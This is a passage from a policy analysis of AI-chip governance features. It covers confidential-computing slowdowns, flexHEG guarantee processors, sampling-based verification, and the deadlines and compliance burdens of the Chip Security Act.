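| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Inference, swapping models | 31–41% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s or 8 B300s | Training | 18–32% |

Asad and Grunseid's main training result is a slowdown of 10–13%, measured as extra time per step. For example, a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, which is 13% more time and 12% less throughput. The run that lost 19% of its throughput used 8-bit numbers, a less precise format meant to speed up training.

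Four of the seven sets of results come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. Nvidia sells the chips, Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, Verma and Drean for Tinfoil, and Yin and Wang for Phala. Such companies have a reason to report small losses. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, slightly more than the average of about 96% over the 14 settings in its own results. Tinfoil and Phala report some of the largest losses in the table, but they also have something to gain from showing that the default software is slow, because part of what they offer is expertise in making it faster. Of the others, Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich and received hardware from Intel, whose processors they also tested. Wang and colleagues work for Anonym, a Mozilla company.

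### Why the figures differ

Most of the variation in how much inference slows down comes from software. Programs for serving models send many small commands and copy data in the background because both are fast on a normal chip. Confidential mode makes both slow, so a setting that speeds up a normal chip can slow down one in confidential mode.

Yin and Wang measured the slowdown by running a test model in vLLM on a B300. With default settings, the chip produced 4,522 tokens a second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode, a loss of 21%. When they turned off the vLLM option that overlaps copying with computing, the confidential chip reached 4,104. Yin and Wang present the remaining loss as about 1%, but they are comparing that speed with a normal chip that also has the option off. An operator who didn't have to use confidential mode would leave the option on and get 4,522, so the loss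 that matters to a developer is 9%.

The slowdown is also smaller when each step involves more work, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer step. Verma and Drean ran a large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. Confidential mode kept 52% of normal throughput with one short request at a time and 70% with 32 long requests at once. Longer answers also reduce the loss. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it fell from 14% for answers of 256 tokens to 1% for answers of 2,048, although repeated runs put the second figure nearer 3%.

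With well-tuned software, heavier use can instead increase the loss. Asad and Grunseid found no loss on eight chips with up to eight requests in progress, but about 5% with 64 or more. Tuning had removed the fixed delay for each command, so the remaining loss came from traffic between chips, which grows with the load. Spreading a model over fewer chips therefore reduces the loss. It was 1.5% on four B200s, compared with about 3% on eight, and the four chips together still delivered 94% of the output of the eight.

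Newer chips tend to lose a larger share of their speed. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and about 26% on the B300 with the same model and a newer version of the software. One would expect this if the arithmetic speeds up but the delays at the links stay the same. A chip that computes for 9 milliseconds and then loses 1 millisecond to encrypted transfers loses 10% of its time. If the next chip computes three times as fast, it takes 3 milliseconds but still loses 1 to transfers, which is 25% of its time. A rule that slowed one year's chips only slightly could therefore slow each new generation more, unless designers also speed up the links, for instance by building encryption hardware into them.

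The slowdown also depends on how often a machine loads a model, which explains the high figure from Martínez Ibarra and colleagues. On a confidential B300, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard method, and 8.4 seconds with a method they designed for confidential mode. Slow loading is a nuisance for a cloud company that switches between customers' models all day, but one five-minute load takes up only about 0.004% of a three-month training run.

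The training results differ partly because the tests used different kinds of training. Verma and Drean compared two ways of adapting a finished model. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, while LoRA adjusts only a small set of added ones. LoRA needs less arithmetic but nearly as many commands and transfers, so the delays take up a larger share of its time. It lost 32% of its speed on eight H200s and 30% on eight B300s, while full fine-tuning lost 18% and 21%. A leading developer's main training runs adjust every parameter and keep the chips busy with arithmetic, so they resemble full fine-tuning and Asad and Grunseid's tests more than LoRA. For such work on eight chips, the evidence suggests a loss of roughly 10–20%.

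That estimate rests on very few runs, because Verma and Drean ran each training test just once with confidential mode on and once with it off. The inference figures also matter for training, because reinforcement learning, now a major part of training, requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers.

### Training on thousands of chips

The worst slowdown figures come from early 2025, before Nvidia released software for confidential training on several chips at once. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote their own encryption code and ran it on H100s to imitate what Nvidia's system might do. On four chips, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model by today's standards.

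The slowdown came from the number of encrypted exchanges. While a model trains, the chips pass partial results around in a ring, and for each pass the sending chip encrypts the data and the receiving chip decrypts it. GPT-2-XL needed 1,704 such operations in every training step. When Lee and colleagues grouped the results into fewer, larger messages, the slowdown on four chips fell to a factor of 3.03.

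Later tests on real systems showed no slowdown that extreme. Lee and colleagues had checked their code against Nvidia's on a single chip, where the results were within 16% of each other, but they had no real multi-chip system to compare it with. Their code encrypted all traffic between chips. Nvidia's Hopper system leaves the links inside a machine unencrypted and instead closes off the whole group of chips from outsiders, which is faster but gives weaker protection. Blackwell encrypts the links, but with purpose-built hardware. For a single machine, the 18–32% losses that Verma and Drean measured on eight chips replace the estimate from Lee and colleagues' emulation.

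None of the training benchmarks used more than eight chips, all in one machine, whereas the largest clusters have more than 100,000. Chips in different machines exchange data over a network, and the network card can normally read a chip's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this on the machines they tested, so data has to go through the CPU and the slow encrypted link at both ends. They did not measure the slowdown. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB a second between normal ones.

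A difference of that size could matter more than everything in the table. Suppose each machine computes for 5 seconds per training step and exchanges 30 GB with the others. At 40 GB a second, the exchange takes 0.75 seconds, and the machine can do it while it computes. At 3 GB a second, the exchange takes 10 seconds, so the step lasts at least twice as long and the cluster loses at least half its throughput. This is only an illustration, since developers could reorganise their training to send less data and newer machines may be faster. But it shows why nobody can apply the 10–20% from eight chips to a whole cluster.

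Engineers would also find a slow cluster harder to fix. Confidential mode disables the usual tools for timing the work inside a chip, because an attacker could use precise timings to infer secrets. Asad and Grunseid had to use cruder measurements for their tests. Without those tools, a developer that spends weeks tuning a large training run might end up with a less efficient one, and comparing the same run with the mode on and off would miss that loss.

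Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to 72 chips in one rack, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. On the same page, Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but that figure comes from the inference tests on the B300. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks, and traffic between them would still cross a network. Until someone publishes a test at that scale, a 10–20% slowdown is better treated as the low end for a large training run in today's confidential mode than as a central estimate.

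## How can the features be designed to cost less?

The large training slowdowns in the benchmarks came from a mode that encrypts everything leaving the chip. A government that only wants to know where a chip is, or roughly what it has been doing, has less burdensome options. Designers can use parts the chip already has, monitor the computation from outside, check only some of it, put the feature in code that they can change later, or leave it switched off until China accepts the same rules. Most of these options make the check easier to defeat or reduce what it can prove.

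### Using what the chip already has

Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain most of what a location check needs. Nvidia burns secret keys into each chip at the factory. *Secure boot* makes the chip reject firmware without a valid signature, and *rollback protection* stops anyone from reinstalling an old version with known flaws. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that Nvidia's existing attestation software for the H100 could provide the core of a location check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports one estimate that such a scheme, with a few dozen landmark servers, would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

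However, Nvidia built these parts to protect cloud customers from hackers and from each other, not to stop a machine's owner from breaking a government's rules. Because keys can be stolen, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead.

The same problem is worse for counting operations. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory use and traffic on its links, which engineers use for debugging. Ansari compares three ways to meter a chip's work and finds that reusing these counters would be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because software can reach them through the firmware and nobody designed them to resist tampering.

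### Watching from outside

A check adds almost no delay if it runs on a separate processor that only observes, and slows the computation most when data has to pass through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers using the plug-in module that manages a server. Data-centre owners can replace this module easily, and it already measures power use. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so an owner could feed it false readings more easily. Power use is hard to fake without altering the hardware, but it can't be used to distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation.

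Another option is to leave the chips unchanged and monitor the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator must produce the matching data and rerun the declared work in a secure facility to show that it gives the same result.

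Traffic between the chips never passes through the device, so the device wouldn't slow a training run. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A similar device could monitor a cluster of Huawei chips, although rerunning the cluster's work would require the same hardware or an accurate simulation of it.

The device checks only what leaves the building, so a secret training run could go ahead if its results stayed inside or leaked out slowly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token that a model sends to customers. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The inspector would also need to be sure that no other cable or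 radio link left the building. So far, Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the device, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100,000 megabits a second. Other researchers have built traffic filters that work at the higher speed, but these lack the safeguards that let both sides trust the result.

### Checking samples

Rerunning all of a developer's work would double the computing it needs. Rerunning a random sample costs far less and can still catch a long violation. Suppose a developer breaks a rule for 1,000 training steps, and an inspector independently checks each step with a probability of 1%. The chance that every check misses the violation is:

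0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

The developer would escape detection about once in 23,000 attempts, and the inspector's checks would add about 1% to the computing. With the same checks, a developer that took only 100 forbidden steps would escape detection 37% of the time, and one that took only ten would escape 90% of the time. Sampling therefore suits rules about large training runs, which take many steps, better than rules about something a developer needs to do only once, such as copying a finished model.

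The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999<sup>3200</sup>). A cluster ten times as large would need the same number of checks, so the relative cost of checking falls as clusters grow.

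This arithmetic assumes that the developer can't predict which steps the inspector will check and can't rewrite the records afterwards. The hashes expose any rewriting, because altered data would no longer match them. The arithmetic also assumes that a check always recognises a violation, which is harder to ensure. If a disguised step passes nine checks out of ten, the chance of catching it falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the developer goes undetected across all 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Disguise is possible because inspectors often have to tolerate small discrepancies. Even honest work doesn't always give identical results when repeated, since chips may add up numbers in a different order and round them differently.

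Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the rerunning also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". Petrie and Aarne would instead put a small processor beside each AI chip to recheck some of its work. They suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 core units in a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

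Sampling can also reduce the cost of storage and encryption. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that a device monitoring a link inside a cluster keep random samples, because recording everything could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds. Petrie and Aarne describe a way for chips to attach a genuine signature to only some of their messages and a dummy to the rest, without revealing which is which. If one message in 100 has a genuine signature, signing work falls by about 99%. But the messages are no longer secret, and someone who alters only a few of them will probably not be caught.

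### Firmware or new silicon

Engineers can add a firmware feature to chips already in use. If it slows training more than expected, they can fix it with an update, whereas a mistake in the circuits can't be fixed until the next chip. Petrie and Aarne compare four levels at which designers could add a feature.

| Level | What changes | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the server's ordinary processor, with signed records | Outsiders can build it without much help from chip designers | The owner can run other software, so it can verify but not enforce |
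| Firmware | Code on the AI chip, network card or another part | Works on installed hardware | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and a well-timed voltage fault may defeat secure boot |
| Retrofitted hardware | A new network card, plug-in processor or sealed case | Works with different makes of chip | Easier to detach from the chip |
| New silicon | Circuits inside the chip or on its board | Sees the most data and is hardest to remove | Needs the chip designer and helps only with future chips |

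The space that new circuits take up is a small part of their cost, less than the engineering or the wait for a new generation of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering up to 10,000 locks across a chip. Each lock would stop an essential circuit when the chip's licence runs out, so an attacker would have to defeat thousands of them without damaging the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 locks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per lock is too few once designers add protection against voltage faults and against attackers who deduce what a circuit is doing from its power use. But doubling the size of every lock would bring the total to only 1%.

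Firmware can be cheaper partly because its rules can change, but buyers worry about who can change them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the chip should accept an update only if enough members of a named group have signed it, such as five of seven governments. An owner might refuse to install a stricter version, so the chip could also require a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest firmware version allowed. Short licences would bring updates in quickly but give operators more renewals to manage. A minimum level of performance that no update could remove would reassure buyers, but nobody could fix a security flaw in that permanent part without users' cooperation.

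### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a design called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. FlexHEG is meant to let rival countries prove to each other how they are using their chips without revealing their models.

One of the design's two main parts is the *guarantee processor*, a small computer with a published design that sits beside the AI chip and monitors its work. It can sign a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without disclosing the exact amount. The owner decides whether to show the statement to anyone. Optionally, the processor's firmware could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that exceeds a set size.

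Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor count the computing behind a model by keeping a table with an entry for every chip whose work has contributed to the data it holds. The processor sends this table along with the data, and the receiver keeps the higher figure wherever both tables have an entry for the same chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate entries give A the correct total of 3,000, whereas adding B's total of 3,000 to A's own 2,000 would count A's work twice and give 5,000.

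A table for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider that small beside the gigabytes that chips exchange, but the added traffic depends on how often chips send the table. A fast network card, at 100 GB a second, needs 0.3 milliseconds to send it. If a chip sent the table before each of 1,000 messages in a ten-second training step, the step could take up to 3% longer. Chips could make the tables smaller by summarising their counts in groups.

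The *secure enclosure* is a sealed case that protects both chips from tampering. A simple version only shows that someone has opened it, like a seal on a medicine bottle. A stronger version might contain a wire mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it. The case would then erase the secret keys or destroy the AI chip, for instance with a surge of voltage.

A sealed case makes cooling and repairs harder. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the case must let out without leaving a hole for an attacker's tools. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Meta's training of Llama 3 that unexpected hardware failures happen about once every 50,000 hours of chip use, so a sealed rack of 72 chips would have one about every four weeks. Not every failure would require a technician to open the rack, but operators would need spare chips inside it or a trusted way to open and reseal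 it. Smaller cases would waste fewer working chips when one failed, but designers would have to fit them closely around each model of chip.

The guarantee processor is most reliable when all data has to pass through it on the way to the AI chip, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an *interlock*. That puts the check back on the path of the computation, so its position matters a great deal. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 GB a second with its memory, 900 GB with neighbouring chips and 128 GB over the connection that leads to the wider network. Assuming that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic would require the following shares of the chip's computing power:

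- about 11% for the memory
- about 3% for the links to neighbouring chips
- about 0.5% for the connection to the wider network

They therefore favour the network card, which a third party could replace and which often has encryption hardware already. Amazon similarly uses its own network cards as a security boundary. But the card doesn't have direct access to what neighbouring chips send each other, so it would have to read the chips' memory instead. Large data-centre companies would also have to replace their own network systems, which could be expensive.

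The estimates include the computation needed for encryption but omit delays. In confidential computing benchmarks, delays in preparing each transfer accounted for much of the slowdown, so the true loss could be well above 3%. On the other hand, dedicated encryption circuits could leave the AI chip free for other work. Ansari notes that nobody had published an answer to how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

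Petrie and Aarne do not estimate the total cost of a finished system either, but they suggest developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. These are targets for the designers, and no prototype has shown that a full system can meet them. They suggest a budget of $10–100 million for developing a working version. Their estimates for the main parts add up to roughly 40–90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Even $100 million is less than 5% of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in a single quarter.

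### Waiting until China is bound too

Chipmakers could build the feature in but leave it off until China accepts the same checks, which is the most direct answer to the complaint that only the West bears the burden. O'Gara and colleagues recommend developing tools that governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future", because hardware takes too long to design after a crisis has begun. Petrie and colleagues imagine a gradual path in which companies first buy the hardware to protect their models from theft, Washington then requires it for some exports, and governments later use it to verify an international agreement.

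China's chips would need the feature as well. Petrie and Aarne's retrofitted version is useful here because engineers can design an interlock without knowing much about the chip behind it, so they could in principle attach one to a Huawei chip as well as an Nvidia one. Both governments would also have to watch chip factories, since either could otherwise build a secret data centre with ungoverned chips.

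Petrie and colleagues argue that such an agreement could last even though each side would be tempted to cheat. In their model, it is stable if each side would detect cheating early enough to limit the cheater's chance of winning the race to 75%, both see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race, and neither values winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A simple calculation gives a similar limit. If the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe nothing, a cheater can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as from complying. A government that thought catastrophe unlikely or valued victory far more highly would still cheat.

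A dormant feature does not slow training, but Western companies would still have to design and test it years before knowing whether China would agree, and enough chips would need to have it when the agreement came. Switching on a feature that nobody had run at scale would also be risky. Petrie and colleagues rely on early commercial use to expose the flaws, so some Western customers would bear the overhead first.

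Buyers may worry about a hidden switch even while it is off. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. It was an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that let officials read private data. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states disable their computers. Intel already sells processors with dormant features through Intel On Demand, but the customer decides whether to pay to activate them. To persuade buyers that a dormant restriction is safe, designers would need to publish the design, let outsiders take apart random samples and require several governments' approval to activate it, all of which would add to the cost.

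### When a cheap check is good enough

How much protection a feature needs depends on who might attack it. An American AI lab that wanted to cheat on a domestic rule would have to hide the tampering from inspectors and trust its employees to stay silent. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat on emissions tests. The secret eventually came out, but the case shows that a large company may try. Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot could in principle be enough against a company, if manufacturers enforce them properly. A state, however, could use specialised laboratories to rewire individual chips, or secretly alter a chip's design before manufacture.

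The most elaborate designs, with sealed cases and interlocks, are mainly for agreements between governments that don't trust each other. Such an agreement would burden China too, while a rule that applied only to American laboratories could use weaker and cheaper checks. Both points make it less likely that the rules would handicap Western developers in a race with China.

The US government would want strong protection for exported chips, even though the rule is one-sided and China would give nothing in return, because a smuggler's customers in China may have physical access to the chips, plenty of money and perhaps help from the state. But it mainly wants to know where the chips are. Better-protected keys or a sealed case would make a location check more expensive to build and maintain, but would hardly slow the chip.

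### Sharing or offsetting the cost

Chip designers could share the cost of development by using the same open designs. OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security processors, so companies wouldn't have to start from nothing, and buyers could check the designs for back doors. CNAS notes that Caliptra belongs to the Open Compute Project, whose members include almost every large chip and computing company. Each designer would still have to fit the shared design into its own chip and test it.

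Governments could pay for some of the research. CNAS suggests several American sources, including DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which could fund risky early work. Public money makes the most sense for tamper-resistant hardware, which a company may not want to develop alone because its competitors would also benefit.

A government could reward companies that add the feature by making their chips easier to export. Burga proposed this in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* for an exception in the export rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. The exception let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent a year without a licence. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. He argued that a blanket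 mandate was reasonable for location checks that use existing parts, but could backfire for features that still needed research.

At Burga's price of $25,000 a chip, the extra 1,500 chips would be worth $37.5 million a year per customer. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, four such customers would bring in about $112 million in gross profit, more than the highest estimate for developing flexHEG. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere, so the reward is much smaller. The incentive also comes from tightening the rules for ordinary chips, which the industry would count as a new cost.

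Huizenga's June text of the Chip Security Act requires a report to include "any recommendations" for more flexible controls on chips that have security mechanisms, but it doesn't oblige the government to adopt those recommendations.

These offsets would mostly help the companies that design and sell chips, not the developers who lose computing power when a feature slows their training. More sales abroad could even leave fewer chips for American developers while chip factories are at full capacity.

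## What delays and compliance costs would a mandate bring?

A feature that barely slows a chip can still delay developers if designers postpone a new chip until the feature is ready, or if inspections and paperwork hold up shipments. Some changes to a chip take a few weeks and others several years, so the delay depends mainly on which part of the machine the law requires designers to change.

### What designers can change, and when

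Designers usually start work on a leading AI chip two to four years before it goes on sale. They first settle the *architecture*, which is the chip's parts and how they connect. Engineers then describe the circuits in code and spend much of the schedule simulating them to find mistakes. Next they turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires, which they send to the factory in a step called *tape-out*.

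The factory makes a set of masks (stencils for printing the circuits) and builds up the chip in about 80 patterned layers. Each layer takes a day to a day and a half, so building the chip takes roughly three to four months. Meanwhile, other teams design the circuit boards for the servers that will use it. When the first samples arrive, engineers test them, finish the firmware and try the chips in servers. Mass production begins some months later.

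The table gives rough ranges for the industry as a whole. They are not estimates for any particular governance feature.

| What changes | Latest point for the change | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | Any time, even after sale | Weeks to months |
| Firmware | Any time, if the chip already has the circuits it needs | Months, mostly for testing and installation |
| Circuit board or plug-in part | Before server makers begin mass production | Six months to a year |
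| A small repair to the silicon | After tests of the first samples | Three to six months |
| New circuits | Before engineers finish the layout | Two to four years |

Intel's response to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in its processors, illustrates the difference between updating firmware and redesigning circuits. Researchers warned Intel in June 2017. Its January 2018 firmware updates made some machines reboot unexpectedly, and Intel asked customers to stop installing them. By mid-March, nine months after the warning, it had released updates for every processor launched in the previous five years. It promised processors with redesigned circuits for the second half of 2018. A location check should be easier than these fixes, because it adds a small function and doesn't have to repair a flaw in the circuits.

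In August 2024 Nvidia announced that it had changed a mask for its Blackwell chips because too many were coming out of the factory defective. Press reports put the delay at three months or more, even though the fix did not change what the chips did.

Chip designers often include a way to turn off a new circuit, so that if it is faulty they can sell the chip without it and fix it in the next generation. A mandate could take away that option by forbidding the sale of chips without a working security feature. A bug in a minor circuit could then delay the whole chip. If the law accepts a substitute, such as an audit, until the feature works, the designer can still ship on time.

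### The bill's deadlines

The Chip Security Act does allow substitutes, at least in the text that Huizenga offered in June 2026. The final wording could still change the timetable. If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have these deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 18 July 2027 | Must report to Congress on suitable mechanisms, with an analysis of their costs |
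| 270 days | 16 September 2027 | Must publish a draft rule |
| 1 year | 20 December 2027 | Must publish the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | 20 December 2028 | Must assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, and repeat this every year for three years |
| 2 years after an assessment | 20 December 2030, for the first | May require the stronger mechanisms |

One year is enough time to add a location check that runs as software or firmware, but far too little to design new circuits. In March 2025, Nvidia's published plans scheduled its Feynman generation for 2028, so its engineers are probably well into that design, and any chip going on sale in December 2027 will have passed tape-out. The June text avoids this problem by limiting the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" and by not directing Commerce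 to require location checks that need new hardware.

Companies may have trouble preparing in time. They would see the draft rule in September and the final one in December, on the day the requirement is due. Unless Commerce grants a grace period, they would have 95 days to prepare, with only a draft to work from. A company that already runs location software could probably manage, but one that had to hire auditors in a dozen countries might have to delay some exports.

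The timetable for stronger mechanisms could be tight for hardware. Rehman counts four years from enactment, but designers would get at most two years' notice after Commerce names the feature. A chip due in December 2030 would need its architecture by about 2027 or 2028, before the first assessment is complete. Designers would have to guess what Commerce would want unless Commerce hinted at it early, for instance in the research plans that the text requires. Since the assessments continue until December 2031, a feature first named in the last one could become compulsory as late as December 2033.

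Earlier versions of the bill set shorter deadlines. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version required the first mechanisms within 180 days, and the earlier text reproduced on congress.wiki required an assessment of further ones within a year. Commerce would also have had to require any further mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas the current bill lets it choose. Rehman suspects that industry pressure led to the longer deadlines, which make complaints about rushed engineering much weaker than they were against the 2025 bill.

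The trade associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to do a feasibility study first. Their letter gave no completion date, and the length of NIST projects varies widely. NIST asked for new encryption methods that could resist quantum computers in December 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, almost eight years later. Its guidelines for protecting firmware took about a year to go from public draft to final version in 2018. A review of location checks would probably be closer to the firmware case, since it would examine existing techniques and wouldn't require new mathematics.

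Even a study of a few months could delay the law by a year. If Congress waited for the result and then used the next annual defence bill, the Act would pass in December 2027 and its first requirement would take effect in December 2028. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Another year of smuggling at that rate would be a considerable drawback of waiting for the study, although nobody knows how many of those chips a location check would have stopped.

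The June text offers a compromise. Commerce would do the study itself in the first seven months, consulting chip companies and outside experts, and the rule would apply only as far as it was consistent with the study's recommendations. The review would be faster than the industry asked for, and Commerce could not abandon the project entirely unless the conditions for a waiver were met.

### Delays inside the government

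The Commerce Department could itself cause delays. Under a related scheme, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave chip designers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allied countries until 13 April this year to apply for approved status (S&P Global, 2026). Days before the deadline, the bureau moved it to 31 December because it needed more time to process applications. Industry representatives and others blamed a lack of staff.

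Kevin Wolf, a former head of the export-control programme, pointed out that the extension let the designers keep the status they already had. The delay therefore did them little harm, but it would have done much more if their permission had lapsed while they waited. Likewise, under a chip mandate, exporters would carry on as before if Commerce were late with a rule, but a company's chips might sit in a warehouse if Commerce were late in approving its security mechanism.

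The Congressional Budget Office expects the bureau to need ten more employees because of the Act, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. The administration had separately proposed a budget increase of $215 million for the bureau, about 90 times the yearly cost of those ten people. But Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. Without it, the bureau would have to move staff away from processing licences, which could slow exports even if every chip already had a working location check.

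### Is the technology ready?

The industry says the mechanisms are untested and perhaps infeasible, while supporters say they already exist. The two sides disagree partly about what would count as ready. A company may be able to build a location check that nobody has run on millions of chips, and even a check that works at that scale for honest customers may fail against a smuggler.

Engineers can now almost certainly build one. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that software for the purpose was "technically feasible to develop". Supporters also point to working prototypes on H100 chips, as Dorsey (2026) does in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage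 Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Foster went further in November 2026, saying that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the *MIT Technology Review* interview. This is weak evidence on its own, because Foster sponsors the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. But the account fits what the company has since done.

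Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a monitoring tool. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. Nvidia gave the software the purpose of preventing smuggling on 30 November 2026, when it announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States.

*Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that the announcement came a week after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and three days before he had to testify in the Senate. The company had political reasons to look cooperative, but it would be unlikely to make its customers use a tool that it expected to damage their machines.

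The evidence that location checks work at scale is good but incomplete. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about as many as one of the largest training clusters contains, and enough to reveal most ordinary faults. But it is less than 1% of the tens of millions of chips and servers that the trade associations say a global scheme would have to track. Those machines vary in age and run on networks of very different quality.

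There is much less evidence about how the software would cope with smugglers. Customers who install it to look after their own equipment have no reason to fake the results, so 100,000 chips run by cooperative customers reveal little about what would happen with someone who did. The trade associations fairly argue that demonstrations in controlled settings don't settle this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the industry has set an impossible condition by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. Nvidia's new requirement could resolve this dispute, because it will bring in companies that didn't volunteer and could provide a year's experience before the Act's first mechanisms are due.

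The strength of the race objection depends on which of these doubts is right. If smugglers can beat the check, the Act achieves less, but American developers lose no time. They would lose time only if the government responded by demanding stronger hardware. To prepare for that possibility, Huizenga's text requires Commerce to examine how each stronger method would affect a chip's performance, whether it would introduce new security flaws and how much it would cost to defeat.

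A mandate for an unproven hardware feature would be far riskier. Suppose a new security circuit has a 10% chance of a flaw that forces designers to make a new set of masks, which would take four months. The average delay is 0.1 × 4 months, or about 12 days, but in practice every buyer of that chip would wait either no extra time or four months. A sensible law would require a hardware feature only after someone had sold chips with it, or would let designers use audits if the feature failed.

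### Who does the recurring work

After a rule takes effect, someone has to carry it out for as long as the chips remain abroad. Commerce chooses among the mechanisms, so no single company would have to do everything in this table.

| Task | Who would do it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Run the location software and keep it connected | The data-centre owner | Continuously |
| Operate landmark servers and check the replies | The chip designer or another trusted company | Continuously |
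| Inspect the site or count the chips | Auditors, whom Commerce would have to specify | Periodically |
| Certify that all chips are accounted for | A US-headquartered cloud company, or another that Commerce finds reliable | Periodically |
| Report chips that fail their checks | Whoever the final rule names | When a failure remains unexplained |
| Supply details for a government record of chips and users | Designers, manufacturers, sellers, shippers and others who handle the chips | On request, if Commerce keeps a record |

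Large American cloud companies would probably find certification the easiest option, although they would have to prove that they control their chips even during repair and disposal. A small data-centre owner in Malaysia could use certification only if the Commerce Department judged the owner reliable, and would more likely have to accept software or inspections.

Inspections are the most laborious option. Rehman argues that they have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can bring equipment back or remove it before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors also have to check more than labels, given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. They could connect a laptop and have each chip sign a new random number, which an empty case could not do.

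The inspector could test a random sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). Testing that many takes a small team a few days, even at a site with 10,000 chips.

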